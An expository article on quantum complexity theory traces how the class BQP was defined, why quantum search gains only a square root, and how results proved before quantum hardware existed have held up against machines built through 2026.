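# Quantum complexity theory before quantum computers: which results lasted and which did not

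## What a theorem about an unbuilt computer can say

Quantum complexity theory studies how much time, memory or information a quantum computer needs to solve a problem, compared with an ordinary computer. A quantum computer stores its data in physical systems that obey quantum mechanics, such as single ions or small superconducting circuits. The physicist Paul Benioff published the first description of a quantum computer in 1980, and in 1985 David Deutsch described a universal one, able in principle to simulate any physical process. The first demonstration of a quantum algorithm on hardware came in 1998, according to Live Science's *History of quantum computing*. By then theorists had proved some of the field's central results.

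Theorists could study quantum computers before any had been built because complexity theory requires only a list of permitted elementary steps and a rule for counting them. Quantum mechanics, which physicists had tested for decades, determined what each step would do.

### Amplitudes and interference

A qubit, the quantum unit of information, is a weighted combination, or superposition, of 0 and 1. Each weight, called an amplitude, is a complex number whose squared magnitude is the probability of measuring that value. A qubit with amplitude 1/√2 for 0 and −1/√2 for 1 is equally likely to be measured as 0 or 1, because the minus sign does not affect the probabilities. A register of n qubits has an amplitude for each of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and the squared magnitudes add up to 1. Measuring the register yields one string and erases the other amplitudes, which no later measurement can recover.

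Gates are the elementary steps that change amplitudes, and the Hadamard gate is the one to know. It turns 0 into a superposition with amplitude 1/√2 for each value. It turns 1 into almost the same thing, except that the amplitude for 1 is now −1/√2. Suppose a qubit starts at 0 and goes through this gate twice. Two paths lead to a final 1:

- 0 → 0 → 1, with amplitude (1/√2) × (1/√2) = 1/2
- 0 → 1 → 1, with amplitude (1/√2) × (−1/√2) = −1/2

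The amplitudes of paths with the same endpoint add. The two paths to a final 0 each have amplitude 1/2, so their total is 1, while the amplitudes of the two paths to a final 1 cancel. A measurement after one gate would have given 0 or 1 with equal probability, but after two gates the result is always 0. This effect is called interference, and if 1 was the wrong answer, interference has eliminated it. A real coin cannot produce this effect. Two tosses also give two paths to a final "tails", each with probability 1/4, but probabilities are never negative, so they add up to 1/2 instead of cancelling.

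With one added step, the example can test whether a function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to each of the inputs 0 and 1, gives both inputs the same value. The step goes between the two Hadamard gates and flips the sign of the amplitude for x whenever f(x) = 1. The final amplitude for 1 is then half the difference between (−1)^f(0) and (−1)^f(1), which is zero if f(0) and f(1) agree and plus or minus one if they differ. A measurement therefore shows whether they agree after a single use of f, whereas an ordinary computer has to look up both values.

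A quantum computer can put all 2ⁿ candidate answers into superposition and check the whole superposition with few gates. Popular accounts often describe this as trying all answers in parallel, which leaves out the measurement. If the computer measures at that point, it gets one random candidate and the verdict on it, which is no better than guessing. To do better, it needs further gates that make the paths to wrong answers cancel and the paths to right answers reinforce each other. Whether such gates exist depends on the structure of the problem. Even in the one-bit example, the measurement reveals only whether f(0) and f(1) agree, not their values.

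Watrous's survey *Quantum Computational Complexity* (2008) uses five kinds of gate: the Hadamard gate, one that multiplies the amplitude for 1 by the imaginary unit i, one that flips a bit when two others are both 1, one that supplies a fresh 0, and one that discards a qubit. Circuits of these gates can approximate any quantum operation on a fixed number of qubits, and each further digit of accuracy requires only modestly more gates. The theory therefore depends little on which working gates engineers eventually build. By the same theorem, the worst operations need exponentially many gates as the number of qubits grows, which puts them out of reach of quantum computers too.

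### Classes, reductions and black boxes

Complexity theorists measure the resources a computation uses as a function of the input's length, n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes fewer steps than some fixed power of n, and this is theorists' working definition of "efficient". A complexity class is the set of problems that some kind of machine can solve within some resource limit, and seven of these classes come up often.

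| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| P | Yes-or-no problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |
| BPP | The same for a computer that may flip coins, with error at most 1/3 on every input; repeating the run and taking the majority answer makes the error as small as one likes |
| NP | Problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an ordinary computer can check in polynomial time |
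| PP | Problems where a coin-flipping computer says yes with probability above 1/2 exactly when the answer is yes; the margin can be too thin for any feasible number of repetitions to detect |
| #P | The counting version of NP: how many valid proofs are there? The answer is a number |
| Polynomial hierarchy (PH) | A tower built on NP by alternating "there exists" and "for all", as in "is there a move such that for every reply there is a winning move?", with a fixed number of alternations |
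| PSPACE | Problems that an ordinary computer solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |

P lies inside both BPP and NP, which both lie inside the polynomial hierarchy. An ordinary computer that could call on a #P counter could solve every problem in the hierarchy. PSPACE contains all the yes-or-no classes in the table. Most theorists believe that each level of the hierarchy adds new problems, but in the decades when this subject developed, nobody proved this, or even that PSPACE is larger than P.

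A computer with polynomial memory can add up the paths of a quantum computation one at a time, so PSPACE contains every problem a quantum computer can decide in polynomial time. An unconditional proof that quantum computers can efficiently solve more problems than ordinary ones would therefore also prove that PSPACE is larger than P. No one has proved this, so theorists who wanted results had to change the question or add an assumption.

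Complexity theorists had two main tools, reductions and complete problems. A reduction is a polynomial-time algorithm that turns every instance of one problem into an instance of another with the same answer, so a fast algorithm for the second problem also gives a fast algorithm for the first. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every problem in the class reduces to it. Proofs can then use that one problem to represent the whole class.

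The other tool is the oracle, or black box, a function that an algorithm may evaluate but not look inside. Each evaluation is a query. The one-bit example above made one query to f where an ordinary computer needs two. Query complexity counts queries and ignores all other work, and the method succeeds because of this simplification. Proving that no program of any kind solves a problem quickly requires reasoning about all programs, but a theorist can prove that a thousand queries are too few by showing that they cannot extract the necessary information.

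### Five kinds of result

What theorists produced with these tools falls into five kinds, which age at very different speeds.

A definition cannot be false, but it may describe something that no machine does or that nobody cares about. BQP, for example, is defined as the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with error at most 1/3. Lower bounds are theorems about every possible algorithm, including ones nobody has thought of. One such theorem shows that any quantum computer needs on the order of √N queries to find one marked item among N. Oracle results also have complete proofs. They show that two classes differ when the machines of both may query the same black box. Relative to one such oracle, BQP contains a problem outside the polynomial hierarchy. Actual problems do not come as black boxes, so what an oracle result implies about ordinary computation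 is a matter of judgement.

A conditional result has the form "if this unproved conjecture holds, then that task is hard". Many theorems about random sampling have this form, and one common assumption is that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse. The last kind of result is an estimate for particular hardware, such as Google's 2019 claim that a supercomputer would need about 10,000 years for a task that Google's chip had finished in 200 seconds. Such an estimate depends on the best classical algorithm known at the time.

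One recent experiment contains both a conditional theorem and an estimate, and only the estimate has needed revision. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, proved that, given two conjectures, no efficient classical program can reproduce the random outputs of a certain family of quantum circuits. They also ran one circuit from the family on an IBM chip and judged it too hard for known simulation methods. IBM (2026) announced the experiment in July as a computation beyond the reach of leading classical methods. Three other researchers then exploited the fact that the circuit's qubits formed a line with open ends, and simulated it with the equivalent of about 159 hours on a single graphics processor. All three are now co-authors of the paper. The revised experiment joins the ends of the line into a ring and leaves the theoretical framework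 unchanged. The group again estimates that simulation is infeasible, but expects the estimate to shift as methods improve.

### When the machines appeared

"Did not yet exist" meant something different in each decade. Live Science gives these dates for the early hardware:

| Year | Machine | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 2 qubits | First run of a quantum algorithm, a search |
| 2001 | 7 qubits | Factored the number 15 |
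| 2011 | D-Wave One, 128 qubits | First commercial machine; it handled one type of optimization problem and could not run general programs |
| 2016 | IBM, 5 qubits | First IBM machine open to the public over the internet |
| 2019 | Google, 53 qubits | First claim to have outrun supercomputers |
| 2023 | Harvard and QuEra, 48 logical qubits | Ran algorithms on qubits with built-in protection against errors |

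Theorems about quantum computers were proved in 1995, before any such machine had run an algorithm, and in 2010, when the best-known computation on one was factoring 15.

The row for 2023 introduces the distinction between physical and logical qubits, which qubit counts tend to omit. Physical qubits are the actual ions, atoms or circuits, and their gates sometimes fail. A logical qubit is one qubit's worth of information spread over several physical ones, so that a program called a decoder can detect faults and work out how to undo them. The Harvard machine used up to 280 atoms for its logical qubits, and later machines of the same type have used up to 448, as *What quantum computer to buy?* (2026) reports.

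Quantinuum's Helios, one of the leading machines of 2026, computes with 98 trapped ions. Any two of them can interact directly, and Ransford, Allman and colleagues measured about one error in every 1,270 two-qubit gates (*Helios*, 2025). IBM's Nighthawk chip has 120 superconducting qubits (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *IBM Adds Nighthawk and Loon to Its Quantum Portfolio*). Its planned successor will have 520, and IBM intends to link two of those chips in 2027 (Gibson, *IBM’s Quantum Nighthawk adds speed and quality*, 2026).

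Error correction has moved quickly on Helios. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) describes storing one logical qubit in 13, then 37, then 73 physical qubits. Failures per million correction cycles fell from about 550 to 38 to 5, though the last figure rests on only three failures in 29,000 runs. The experiments tested memory and a restricted set of gates that ordinary computers can simulate easily, and the decoding was done afterwards. On December 2 Quantinuum reported a logical computation with a full set of gates, during which graphics processors did the decoding in real time (Ur Rehman, 2026, *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation*).

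Existing quantum computers are still far from the one in the theorems. Proctor, Hart and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the computational power of quantum computers*, ran random circuits of increasing size on several machines and recorded the largest that each could complete with about 61% of the ideal signal intact. Google's 105-qubit Willow chip managed 216 operations and a 156-qubit IBM machine 204, both using only six qubits. Helios reached 1,504 operations on 16 qubits. Factoring a number of the size used in RSA-2048, a common encryption standard, would take roughly 250 million operations by the same measure, five orders of magnitude more. The group calculates that at the pace of improvement since 2018, physical qubits alone would not close this gap until between 2050 and 2070, which is why builders are pursuing logical qubits. With its qubits encoded in a simple error-correcting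 code, Helios completed 40 operations on four logical qubits.

Quantum computers exist, but no one has yet built the kind the theorems describe, which has as many qubits as the input requires and runs for any polynomial number of steps without a fatal error.

### Three tests

How well a result about an unbuilt machine has lasted depends on whether it is still true, whether it describes the machines that engineers later built, and whether anyone still relies on it.

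Whether a result is true is the easiest thing to check about it, though not trivial. Proofs can contain mistakes, conjectures can turn out to be false, and a better classical algorithm can invalidate an estimate in a few weeks.

The answer to the second question depends on whether a theorem promises a speedup or sets a limit. A theorem that a quantum computer can do something fast usually assumes enough working gates, so it describes Helios only for very small inputs. A lower bound on queries already applies to Helios. Noise is a quantum process, and a perfect machine with some extra qubits could reproduce its effects without making more queries, so a faulty machine can never get by with fewer queries than the bound allows. Before any hardware existed, theorists could therefore be more certain about the limits of quantum computers than about what the machines would achieve.

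Which results people rely on depends on their work as well as on what has been proved. Theorists rely on the definition of BQP whenever they state a new result about it. Cryptographers rely on hardware estimates to decide how soon to replace a cipher, even though those estimates keep changing. Experimenters rely on conditional theorems to choose a task for a new chip, as the IBM and Chicago group did.

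## Defining the class BQP, 1985 to 1997

BQP grew out of a problem in physics. In 1982 Richard Feynman pointed out that the natural way to simulate a quantum system on an ordinary computer takes exponentially long, because the program has to store an amplitude for every configuration of the particles and keep updating them all. For 200 two-state particles, that means 2²⁰⁰ amplitudes, about 10⁶⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Feynman suggested simulating quantum systems on quantum machines instead.

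If no better classical method exists, quantum machines can efficiently do something that ordinary computers cannot. To define a complexity class that captured this possible advantage, theorists needed an exact description of the machine. They also needed to know that "polynomial time" would mean the same thing however someone built it.

### Deutsch's machine and its missing speed

An ordinary Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each internal state and each symbol under the head, the table fixes the symbol to write, the next state and the direction to move. In the quantum version that David Deutsch described in 1985, the table instead assigns an amplitude to every combination of symbol, state and direction. After a few steps the machine is in a superposition of configurations, each with its own tape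 contents, head position and state. The rules must keep the squared magnitudes of the configurations' amplitudes adding up to 1, which forces every step to be reversible.

Deutsch also constructed a universal quantum machine, one that can run the program of any other. *Quantum Complexity Theory* (Bernstein and Vazirani, 1997) pointed out that its running time grew exponentially with the number of steps it simulated. This did not affect Deutsch's question, which was what quantum machines can compute at all. Buhrman explains in *Turing in Quantumland* that they compute nothing new, and that the gain from quantum mechanics is in efficiency. But the exponential slowdown made Deutsch's machine unsuitable for complexity theory. A problem might have taken n² steps on one quantum machine and 2ⁿ on another, so nobody could have defined a single set of problems that quantum computers solve efficiently.

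Bernstein and Vazirani removed the slowdown in 1993, in the conference version of their paper. Their universal machine takes the description of any quantum Turing machine, an input, a number of steps T and a permitted error ε. It produces a superposition within distance ε of the correct one, in time polynomial in T, the input's length and 1/ε. (The distance between two superpositions is the length of the difference between their lists of amplitudes, treated as vectors.)

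The construction works because a single step changes only the machine's state and the tape near the head. The step is therefore a quantum operation of limited size, which the universal machine breaks into rotations that each mix two amplitudes. It approximates each of these by repeating one fixed rotation of a single bit. Two groups of researchers later showed that a rotation with amplitudes 3/5 and 4/5 is enough. It turns a qubit through about 53.13 degrees, an irrational fraction of a full turn, so its multiples come arbitrarily close to every angle. For example, sixty-one repetitions make nine full turns plus 0.94 degrees. The rest of the universal machine's work is ordinary deterministic computation.

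Ordinary operations such as looping and branching caused most of the difficulty, because two paths interfere only if they reach the same configuration at the same step. A loop that runs three times on one path and four times on another can ruin the interference. Bernstein and Vazirani had to rebuild looping, branching and running one program after another so that every step stayed reversible and the timing matched. They proved that if an ordinary computer can evaluate a function in polynomial time, and the output's length depends only on the input's length, then a reversible machine can compute the function, keeping the input beside the output, in a time that also depends only on the input's length.

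### Why the model is digital

Amplitudes vary continuously, which raised the suspicion that a quantum computer is an analog device. A machine that computes with exact real numbers is unrealistic, because a real number has infinitely many digits and no laboratory can set a value with infinite precision. Bernstein and Vazirani answered that a quantum computer needs very few digits.

Suppose a faulty gate leaves the amplitudes at a distance δ from where they should be. Applying the same quantum gates to the correct and incorrect vectors preserves the distance between them, so later gates do not amplify the error. Each new faulty gate can add at most another δ, so the total error after T gates is at most T × δ. In many analog devices, by contrast, each step amplifies earlier errors.

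A computation of a million gates, each off by one part in 10⁸, therefore ends within 10⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 0.01 of the ideal state. Bernstein and Vazirani's bound converts this distance into a change of at most 0.04 in the probability of any outcome. If the ideal machine errs with probability 1/3, the imperfect one errs with probability at most 0.38, and taking the majority of many runs still makes the probability of error negligible.

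One part in 10⁸ corresponds to about 27 binary digits. A computation twice as long needs gates twice as accurate, and so one more digit, which means that T steps require only O(log T) digits. An early version of the paper allowed the number of digits to grow polynomially with T. Richard Lipton objected that an amplitude stands for something physical, such as the angle of a polarizer, and that specifying it to k binary digits means setting it to within one part in 2ᵏ. No experimenter could do this for a million digits.

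The accuracy required by the bound rises with T, so the bound doesn't guarantee that gates of a fixed quality are good enough for every computation. Peter Shor's 1994 algorithm for factoring in polynomial time is an example. *A Sharp Noise Threshold for Shor's Quantum Factoring and Discrete Log Algorithms* (2026) determines how much error the algorithm tolerates in the rotations of its Fourier transform, the step that extracts the answer. At any fixed level of error, the algorithm fails on large classes of sufficiently long numbers with probability exponentially close to 1. Factoring is still in BQP, whose definition assumes perfect gates. But a physical machine can use Shor's algorithm to factor numbers of every length in polynomial time only if engineers can make the rotations as precise as each input requires. They hope to achieve this precision through error correction, whose theoretical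 basis is the threshold theorem.

### From tapes to circuits

In 1989 Deutsch introduced a second description of quantum computers, the quantum circuit, which is a list of gates and the qubits they act on. In 1993 Andrew Yao proved that circuits and quantum Turing machines are polynomially equivalent. A machine that runs for T steps can visit at most T cells on either side of its starting point, so a circuit can store those cells in qubits and use a layer of gates for each step. Conversely, a quantum Turing machine can read a list of gates from its tape and apply them one by one.

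A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem for all inputs takes a different circuit for each length. In the modern definition, a problem is in BQP if an ordinary polynomial-time program can write down, for every input length, a circuit of gates from a fixed finite set that answers correctly with probability at least 2/3. Without the requirement that a program can write down the circuits, they could encode answers to problems that no computer can solve. BPP lies inside BQP because reversible gates can do everything an ordinary program does, and a Hadamard gate followed by a measurement acts as a fair coin flip.

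Defining the class with a fixed finite set of gates would be a problem if the choice of set mattered. Repeating a single rotation until it lands near the right angle takes roughly 1/ε gates for an accuracy of ε, or about 100 million gates for 10⁻⁸. Robert Solovay and Alexei Kitaev independently found a method that needs far fewer. Their theorem applies to any finite gate set that contains the inverse of each of its gates and whose products come arbitrarily close to every operation. Such a set can approximate any operation on a fixed number of qubits to accuracy ε with a number of gates polynomial in log(1/ε).

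The standard proof improves a rough approximation in rounds. If a sequence of gates comes within ε of the target, the remaining correction is a tiny operation that can be written as "do V, do W, undo V, undo W", where V and W are each about √ε from doing nothing. The proof replaces V and W with approximations that are off by ε. Most of their errors cancel when the operations are undone, so the corrected sequence is off by only about ε^1.5. Each round makes the sequence five times as long. Ignoring constant factors, an error of 10⁻² falls to 10⁻³, then to about 10⁻⁴·⁵, 10⁻⁶·⁷⁵ and 10⁻¹⁰, so four rounds, which make the sequence 625 times as long, do better than 100 million repetitions.

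Moving a computation from one such gate set to another therefore costs little, and BQP contains the same problems whichever set its definition names.

### Amplitudes that contain the answers

Limiting the number of digits still allows another kind of cheating, in which the digits hold information that no program could compute. In 1997 Leonard Adleman, Jonathan DeMarrais and Ming-Deh Huang proved that BQP machines allowed to use any complex numbers as amplitudes can solve undecidable problems, which no ordinary computer can solve in any amount of time.

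A single angle can encode which computer programs halt. Its size, as a fraction of a full turn, is a number in base 8 whose i-th digit is 1 if the i-th program eventually halts and 0 if it runs for ever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can compute all of these digits. To find the i-th digit, a qubit starts at 0 and is rotated by this angle 8^(i−1) times. The first i − 1 digits contribute only whole turns, which have no effect. If the i-th digit is 1, at least an eighth of a turn is left over, and a measurement gives 1 at least half the time. If the digit is 0, at most 1/56 of a turn is left over, and a measurement gives 1 at most about one time in eighty. Repeating the procedure a few times is enough to distinguish the two cases with high probability.

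The number of rotations grows exponentially with i, but if question i is written as a string of 8^i ones, the machine's running time is polynomial in the length of its input. The precision bound does not remove the problem of uncomputable angles, because a computation of 8^i steps is sensitive to roughly 3i binary digits of the angle, and there may be no way to compute even those few digits.

Bernstein and Vazirani had described the same danger for coin-flipping machines with arbitrary probabilities. They excluded it by allowing only amplitudes that an ordinary program can calculate to n binary digits in time polynomial in n. Within that limit, the choice of amplitudes hardly matters, because Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang proved that rational amplitudes are enough to give all of BQP.

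### Counting paths in pairs

Bernstein and Vazirani also showed that an ordinary computer with access to a #P counter could solve every problem in BQP. Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang strengthened this result to BQP ⊆ PP. The argument uses little more than the path sums that explain interference.

Circuits for BQP need only Hadamard and Toffoli gates. An extra qubit can keep track of real and imaginary parts, so the amplitudes don't need to be complex. A Toffoli gate flips one bit when two others are both 1, so it sends each string of bits to a single string. A Hadamard gate splits each path in two, so a circuit with h Hadamard gates has 2ʰ paths, each with amplitude plus or minus 1/√(2ʰ). To find the probability of a final string, one adds up the signs of the paths that end there, squares the sum and divides by 2ʰ. Squaring the sum multiplies each sign by every sign, so the probability depends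 on pairs of paths.

A coin-flipping computer can sample such pairs. It picks two paths at random and follows both to the end.

- If they end in different strings, it answers by tossing a coin.
- If they end in the same string and have the same sign, it gives the answer that the string stands for.
- If they end in the same string with opposite signs, it gives the opposite answer.

The chance of "yes" is then 1/2 + (P_yes − P_no)/2ʰ⁺¹, where P_yes and P_no are the probabilities that the quantum circuit outputs yes and no. This is above 1/2 exactly when the circuit is more likely to output yes than no, as PP requires.

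A small test case applies two Hadamard gates to a qubit that starts at 0, with a final 0 meaning "yes". There are four paths, so there are 16 ordered pairs of paths. In eight pairs, the paths end in different strings, and the coin gives "yes" for four of these pairs on average. In four pairs, both paths end at 0 with equal signs, which gives "yes". In the other four, both paths end at 1; two of these pairs agree in sign and give "no", and two disagree and give "yes". The average total is 10 "yes" results out of 16, or 5/8, which matches the formula's value of 1/2 + 1/8.

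The theorem sets an upper limit on what quantum computers can do, but it does not provide a practical way to simulate one. With 100 Hadamard gates and the usual error of 1/3, the chance of "yes" differs from 1/2 by about 10⁻³¹, and detecting so small a bias would take roughly 10⁶² runs.

### Other machines, the same problems

A definition based on quantum Turing machines or circuits might still have missed some better way to compute with quantum physics. Physicists later proposed machines that look nothing like circuits, and theorists compared each with BQP.

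An adiabatic computer starts in the lowest-energy state of a simple system and slowly changes the forces until the lowest-energy state encodes the answer. If the change is slow enough compared with the energy gap to the next state, the system stays in its lowest-energy state. Edward Farhi and colleagues proposed this method in 2000, with NP-complete problems in mind. A circuit can imitate the process by cutting the time into short slices and approximating each with a few gates. Dorit Aharonov and colleagues proved in 2004 that an adiabatic computer can also imitate any circuit. For any circuit, they constructed a system whose lowest-energy state is a superposition of all the stages of the circuit's computation, and showed that the gap shrinks only polynomially as the circuit grows.

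Measurement-based computers use no gates once the computation has begun. In 2001, Robert Raussendorf and Hans Briegel showed how to compute by starting with a large grid of entangled qubits, whose joint state cannot be described by listing a state for each qubit, and measuring them one at a time. Each measurement destroys a qubit and passes its information to the neighbours in altered form, which has the same effect as a gate. The outcomes are random, so the experimenter adjusts the direction of later measurements to compensate. Circuits can in turn prepare the grid and perform the measurements, so the two models solve the same problems in polynomial time.

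The topological model, which Kitaev proposed in 1997, stores information in particle-like disturbances of a flat material. Moving these disturbances around one another changes the amplitudes in a way that depends only on how their paths wind, so small deviations in the paths have no effect. Michael Freedman, Kitaev and Zhenghan Wang proved that circuits can simulate such a system efficiently. Freedman, Michael Larsen and Wang proved that some of these systems can carry out any circuit.

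Each of the three has advantages for an engineer, but none can efficiently solve a larger class of problems. This agreement is the best evidence that BQP reflects quantum mechanics rather than the design of a particular machine, but it is not proof, since any list of models may be incomplete. In 1997 Bernstein and Vazirani still considered quantum cellular automata, in which every cell of a grid updates at once, an open case.

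### Zero error, and a class that depends on its gates

EQP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a quantum computer solves in polynomial time with no chance of error. It looks like a minor variation on BQP, and the earliest quantum speedups were error-free. In 1992 Deutsch and Richard Jozsa published a larger version of the one-bit test for whether a function's values agree. A quantum computer solves this problem exactly, whereas an ordinary computer that must never be wrong can need exponentially many queries. An ordinary computer that can flip coins solves it easily if it may sometimes err, which is one reason attention moved to BQP.

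Unlike BQP, EQP also depends on the choice of gates, because it requires exact answers and, as *Quantum Catalytic Space* (2025) notes, a finite gate set is universal only up to approximation. For instance, circuits of Hadamard and Toffoli gates produce only amplitudes that are whole numbers divided by a power of √2, so they cannot produce exactly 3/5. The Solovay-Kitaev theorem shows that such circuits can get very close to 3/5, which is sufficient for BQP but not for EQP.

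A small change in a problem can make an exact quantum algorithm inexact, as a result from November 2026 shows. *EQP ⊆ IP Does Not Relativize* (Oral and Podder, 2026) considers two black-box functions, one of which has a correlation of exactly +1/2 or exactly −1/2 with the Fourier transform of the other, and the task is to find the sign. A simple quantum test gives a certain outcome with probability p = 3/4 for the plus sign and 1/4 for the minus sign. Running the test forwards, backwards and forwards again, with suitable sign flips in between, changes that probability to p(3 − 4p)², which is 0 when p = 3/4 and 1 when p = 1/4. Three queries therefore determine the sign with certainty, and the circuit can be built from a fixed set of three gates. If the correlation were 0.49 instead of 0.5, the algorithm would have an error of about 3 in 10,000, so it would no longer be exact, though BQP allows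 an error of that size.

Theorists have often solved practical problems exactly by allowing quantum gates tailored to the input. In 2003 Michele Mosca and Christof Zalka used rotations chosen this way to make Shor's algorithm exact for discrete logarithms, a problem related to factoring. *Exact quantum splitting and the structure of finite algebras* (2026) also permits exact rotations whose parameters an ordinary program computes from the input. It shows this in its name for its version of EQP, following Adleman, DeMarrais and Huang, who added a subscript to the class to specify the permitted amplitudes.

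In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of exact quantum factoring over a fixed finite gate set, listed under that title in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). An unreleased model produced the proof, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Factoring, the best-known problem in BQP, therefore has a zero-error algorithm that does not rely on a new gate for each number. The result does not make EQP independent of the choice of gates in general. Since every physical gate is slightly wrong, no laboratory could observe the difference between a zero-error algorithm and one with a very small chance of error.

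### What became of the quantum Turing machine

Deutsch's quantum Turing machine and the theorems about it are still sound, but few people now use the machine. In 2008 Watrous described the circuit as the most commonly studied model of quantum computation. One reason is that a circuit stops when its gates run out, while it is hard to tell when a quantum Turing machine has finished. Buhrman explains that some paths may have reached the final state while others are still running, and that checking may collapse the superposition and spoil the computation. The usual remedy is to add a qubit that signals the end and to measure only that qubit during the computation. It also matters whether the tape has an end. A machine that does nothing but move its head to the right is valid on a tape that is infinite in both directions, but it violates the laws of quantum mechanics on a tape with a left end,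 because no earlier configuration leads to the one in which the head is on the first cell.

The term "quantum Turing machine" is still used, but it can refer to a different model from Deutsch's. *Quantum Catalytic Space* uses it for an ordinary Turing machine that applies gates from a fixed set to an attached quantum tape and register. This machine lacks Deutsch's table of amplitudes, which could put the head itself into a superposition of positions. Real quantum computers work in a similar way to the newer model, with a conventional processor sending instructions to the qubits.

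BQP outlasted the quantum Turing machine that first defined it. *Succinct Infinite-Horizon Lyapunov and LQR Value Problems Are BQP-Complete* (2026) shows that certain problems from control theory, the mathematics of steering systems over time, are as hard as any problem in BQP. The relevant reduction uses circuits of Hadamard and Toffoli gates, so a reader can follow the proof without knowing how a quantum Turing machine works. The class could survive the change of model because Yao's equivalence, the precision bound and the Solovay–Kitaev theorem had together shown that the details of the machine don't affect which problems it solves in polynomial time.

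## The proof that quantum search gains only a square root

Once theorists had defined BQP, they could ask whether it contains all of NP. After Shor's factoring algorithm appeared in 1994, it seemed possible that interference could also pick out the right answer to any NP problem in polynomial time. Charles Bennett, Ethan Bernstein, Gilles Brassard and Umesh Vazirani proved that this cannot work for a program that can only check candidate answers, because such a program needs on the order of √N checks to find one right answer among N candidates.

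Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues found this limit before anyone knew an algorithm that reached it, as *An information-theoretic analysis of Grover's algorithm* recounts. The order is hard to tell from the original papers because each cites the other. In *Strengths and Weaknesses of Quantum Computing*, Bennett, Bernstein and colleagues (1996) mention Lov Grover's search algorithm as evidence that nobody can improve their bound. In *A fast quantum mechanical algorithm for database search*, Grover (1996) repeats their argument and thanks Bernstein for it.

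### The hybrid argument

Suppose at most one of N items is marked, and a black box answers 1 for a marked item and 0 for any other. An algorithm makes T queries and must report whether there is a marked item. To be right in both cases, it has to end in clearly different states depending on whether there is one. Zalka (1997), in *Grover's quantum searching algorithm is optimal*, gives a compact version of the proof that this takes many queries.

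1. Run the algorithm with the empty box. Each query is a superposition of questions about different items, and the squared amplitude on an item is that item's weight in the query. The weights in one query add up to at most 1, so T queries have a total weight of at most T.
2. The N items share this total, so at least one of them, y, receives no more than T/N over the whole run.
3. Now mark y and run the algorithm again. The box behaves differently only on the part of each query that asks about y. If y has weight w in a query, that part has length √w. The most the box can do is reverse its sign, which moves the state by 2√w.
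4. Switch the queries from the empty box to the marked one, one at a time. This gives a series of hybrid runs, which lend the argument its name. Each switch moves the final state by at most 2√w, because later gates and queries preserve distances.
5. The weights of y add up to at most T/N, and the sum of their square roots is largest when they are all equal. Each is then 1/N, so the final state has moved by at most 2T/√N.

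Bernstein and Vazirani's bound shows that a distance of δ changes the probability of any answer by at most 4δ. An algorithm with error at most 1/3 must raise its probability of "yes" by at least 1/3 when y becomes the marked item. The distance must therefore be at least 1/12, so T must be at least √N/24. With a million items and ten queries, there is always an item whose marking moves the final state by at most 0.02 and changes the probability of "yes" by at most 0.08.

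The square root comes from step 3. If an ordinary program picks items at random, the weight of an item is the probability of querying it, and T queries find the marked item with probability T/N. In the quantum case, the box acts on an amplitude, which is the square root of the weight. Amplitudes from successive queries can add up, so while T is small, the chance of success is about 4T²/N.

The bound holds whatever gates are used between queries, however hard they are to build. Measuring halfway through does not help, since extra qubits can replace the classical electronics that would react to the result. The bound also does not depend on an adversary choosing y. Bennett and colleagues proved that for a black box filled at random, quantum computers need time of order 2^(n/2) to solve all of NP, where n is the length of the strings and N = 2ⁿ.

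### Grover's algorithm as a rotation

Grover's algorithm starts with an amplitude of 1/√N on every item and then repeats two operations. The first, a query, reverses the sign of the marked item's amplitude. The second, "inversion about the average", replaces each amplitude a with 2m − a, where m is the average of all the amplitudes. This inversion can be carried out by applying a Hadamard gate to every qubit, flipping the sign of every string's amplitude except that of 00…0, and applying the Hadamard gates again.

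With four items, each amplitude starts at 1/2. The query changes them to 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2, whose average is 1/4. Inverting about 1/4 gives 0, 0, 0 and 1, so a measurement finds the marked item with certainty after one query.

For larger N, we can draw the state as an arrow in a plane. One axis stands for the marked item and the other for an equal superposition of the rest. At the start, the arrow makes a small angle θ with the second axis, where sin θ = 1/√N. The two operations in each round are reflections, and together they rotate the arrow by 2θ towards the marked axis. After T rounds the angle is (2T + 1)θ, and the probability of success is the square of its sine. The arrow reaches the marked axis, where the angle is a quarter turn, after about (π/4)√N rounds.

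For a million items, that is 785 queries, compared with an average of 500,000 for an ordinary computer. Continuing past 785 lowers the probability of success, because the arrow keeps turning, and after 1,570 queries the probability is almost back to zero. According to Zalka, stopping a little early and starting again if the measurement fails reduces the average number of queries by about 12%.

A careful version of the hybrid argument shows that finding the item with certainty takes at least √(N/2) queries, about 0.71√N. Grover's algorithm uses 0.79√N. The gap arises because the argument adds up the displacements as if they all pointed in the same direction, whereas a state of fixed length can only move along an arc. Zalka closed the gap by accounting for this curve, proving that for any number of queries up to Grover's π/4 × √N, no quantum algorithm has a higher chance of success than Grover's.

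### What the bound leaves open

Grover's example was a phone directory with its entries in random order. If the entries are sorted, twenty look-ups are enough to find one among a million, because each look-up halves the range. The lower bound applies only when a query about one item reveals nothing about where to look next, so the faster search of a sorted directory doesn't contradict it.

NP problems usually come with information that can narrow the search. The satisfiability problem, for instance, asks whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of clauses. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ settings, and Grover's algorithm would search them with roughly 9 × 10¹⁴ queries. But a program can also read the clauses. If a clause contains only one variable, it fixes that variable's value and rules out half the settings. If no clause contains more than two variables,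 an ordinary computer can solve the problem in polynomial time.

A proof that NP is not contained in BQP would have to rule out every polynomial-time quantum algorithm that reads a formula's clauses. Since BQP contains P, it would also prove that P and NP differ, which counting queries to a black box cannot do. Bennett and colleagues said explicitly that their theorem leaves NP ⊆ BQP possible. They had excluded a polynomial-time quantum method that solves every NP problem without using the problem's structure. Grover's algorithm also ignores that structure, and it gains only a square root over classical search.

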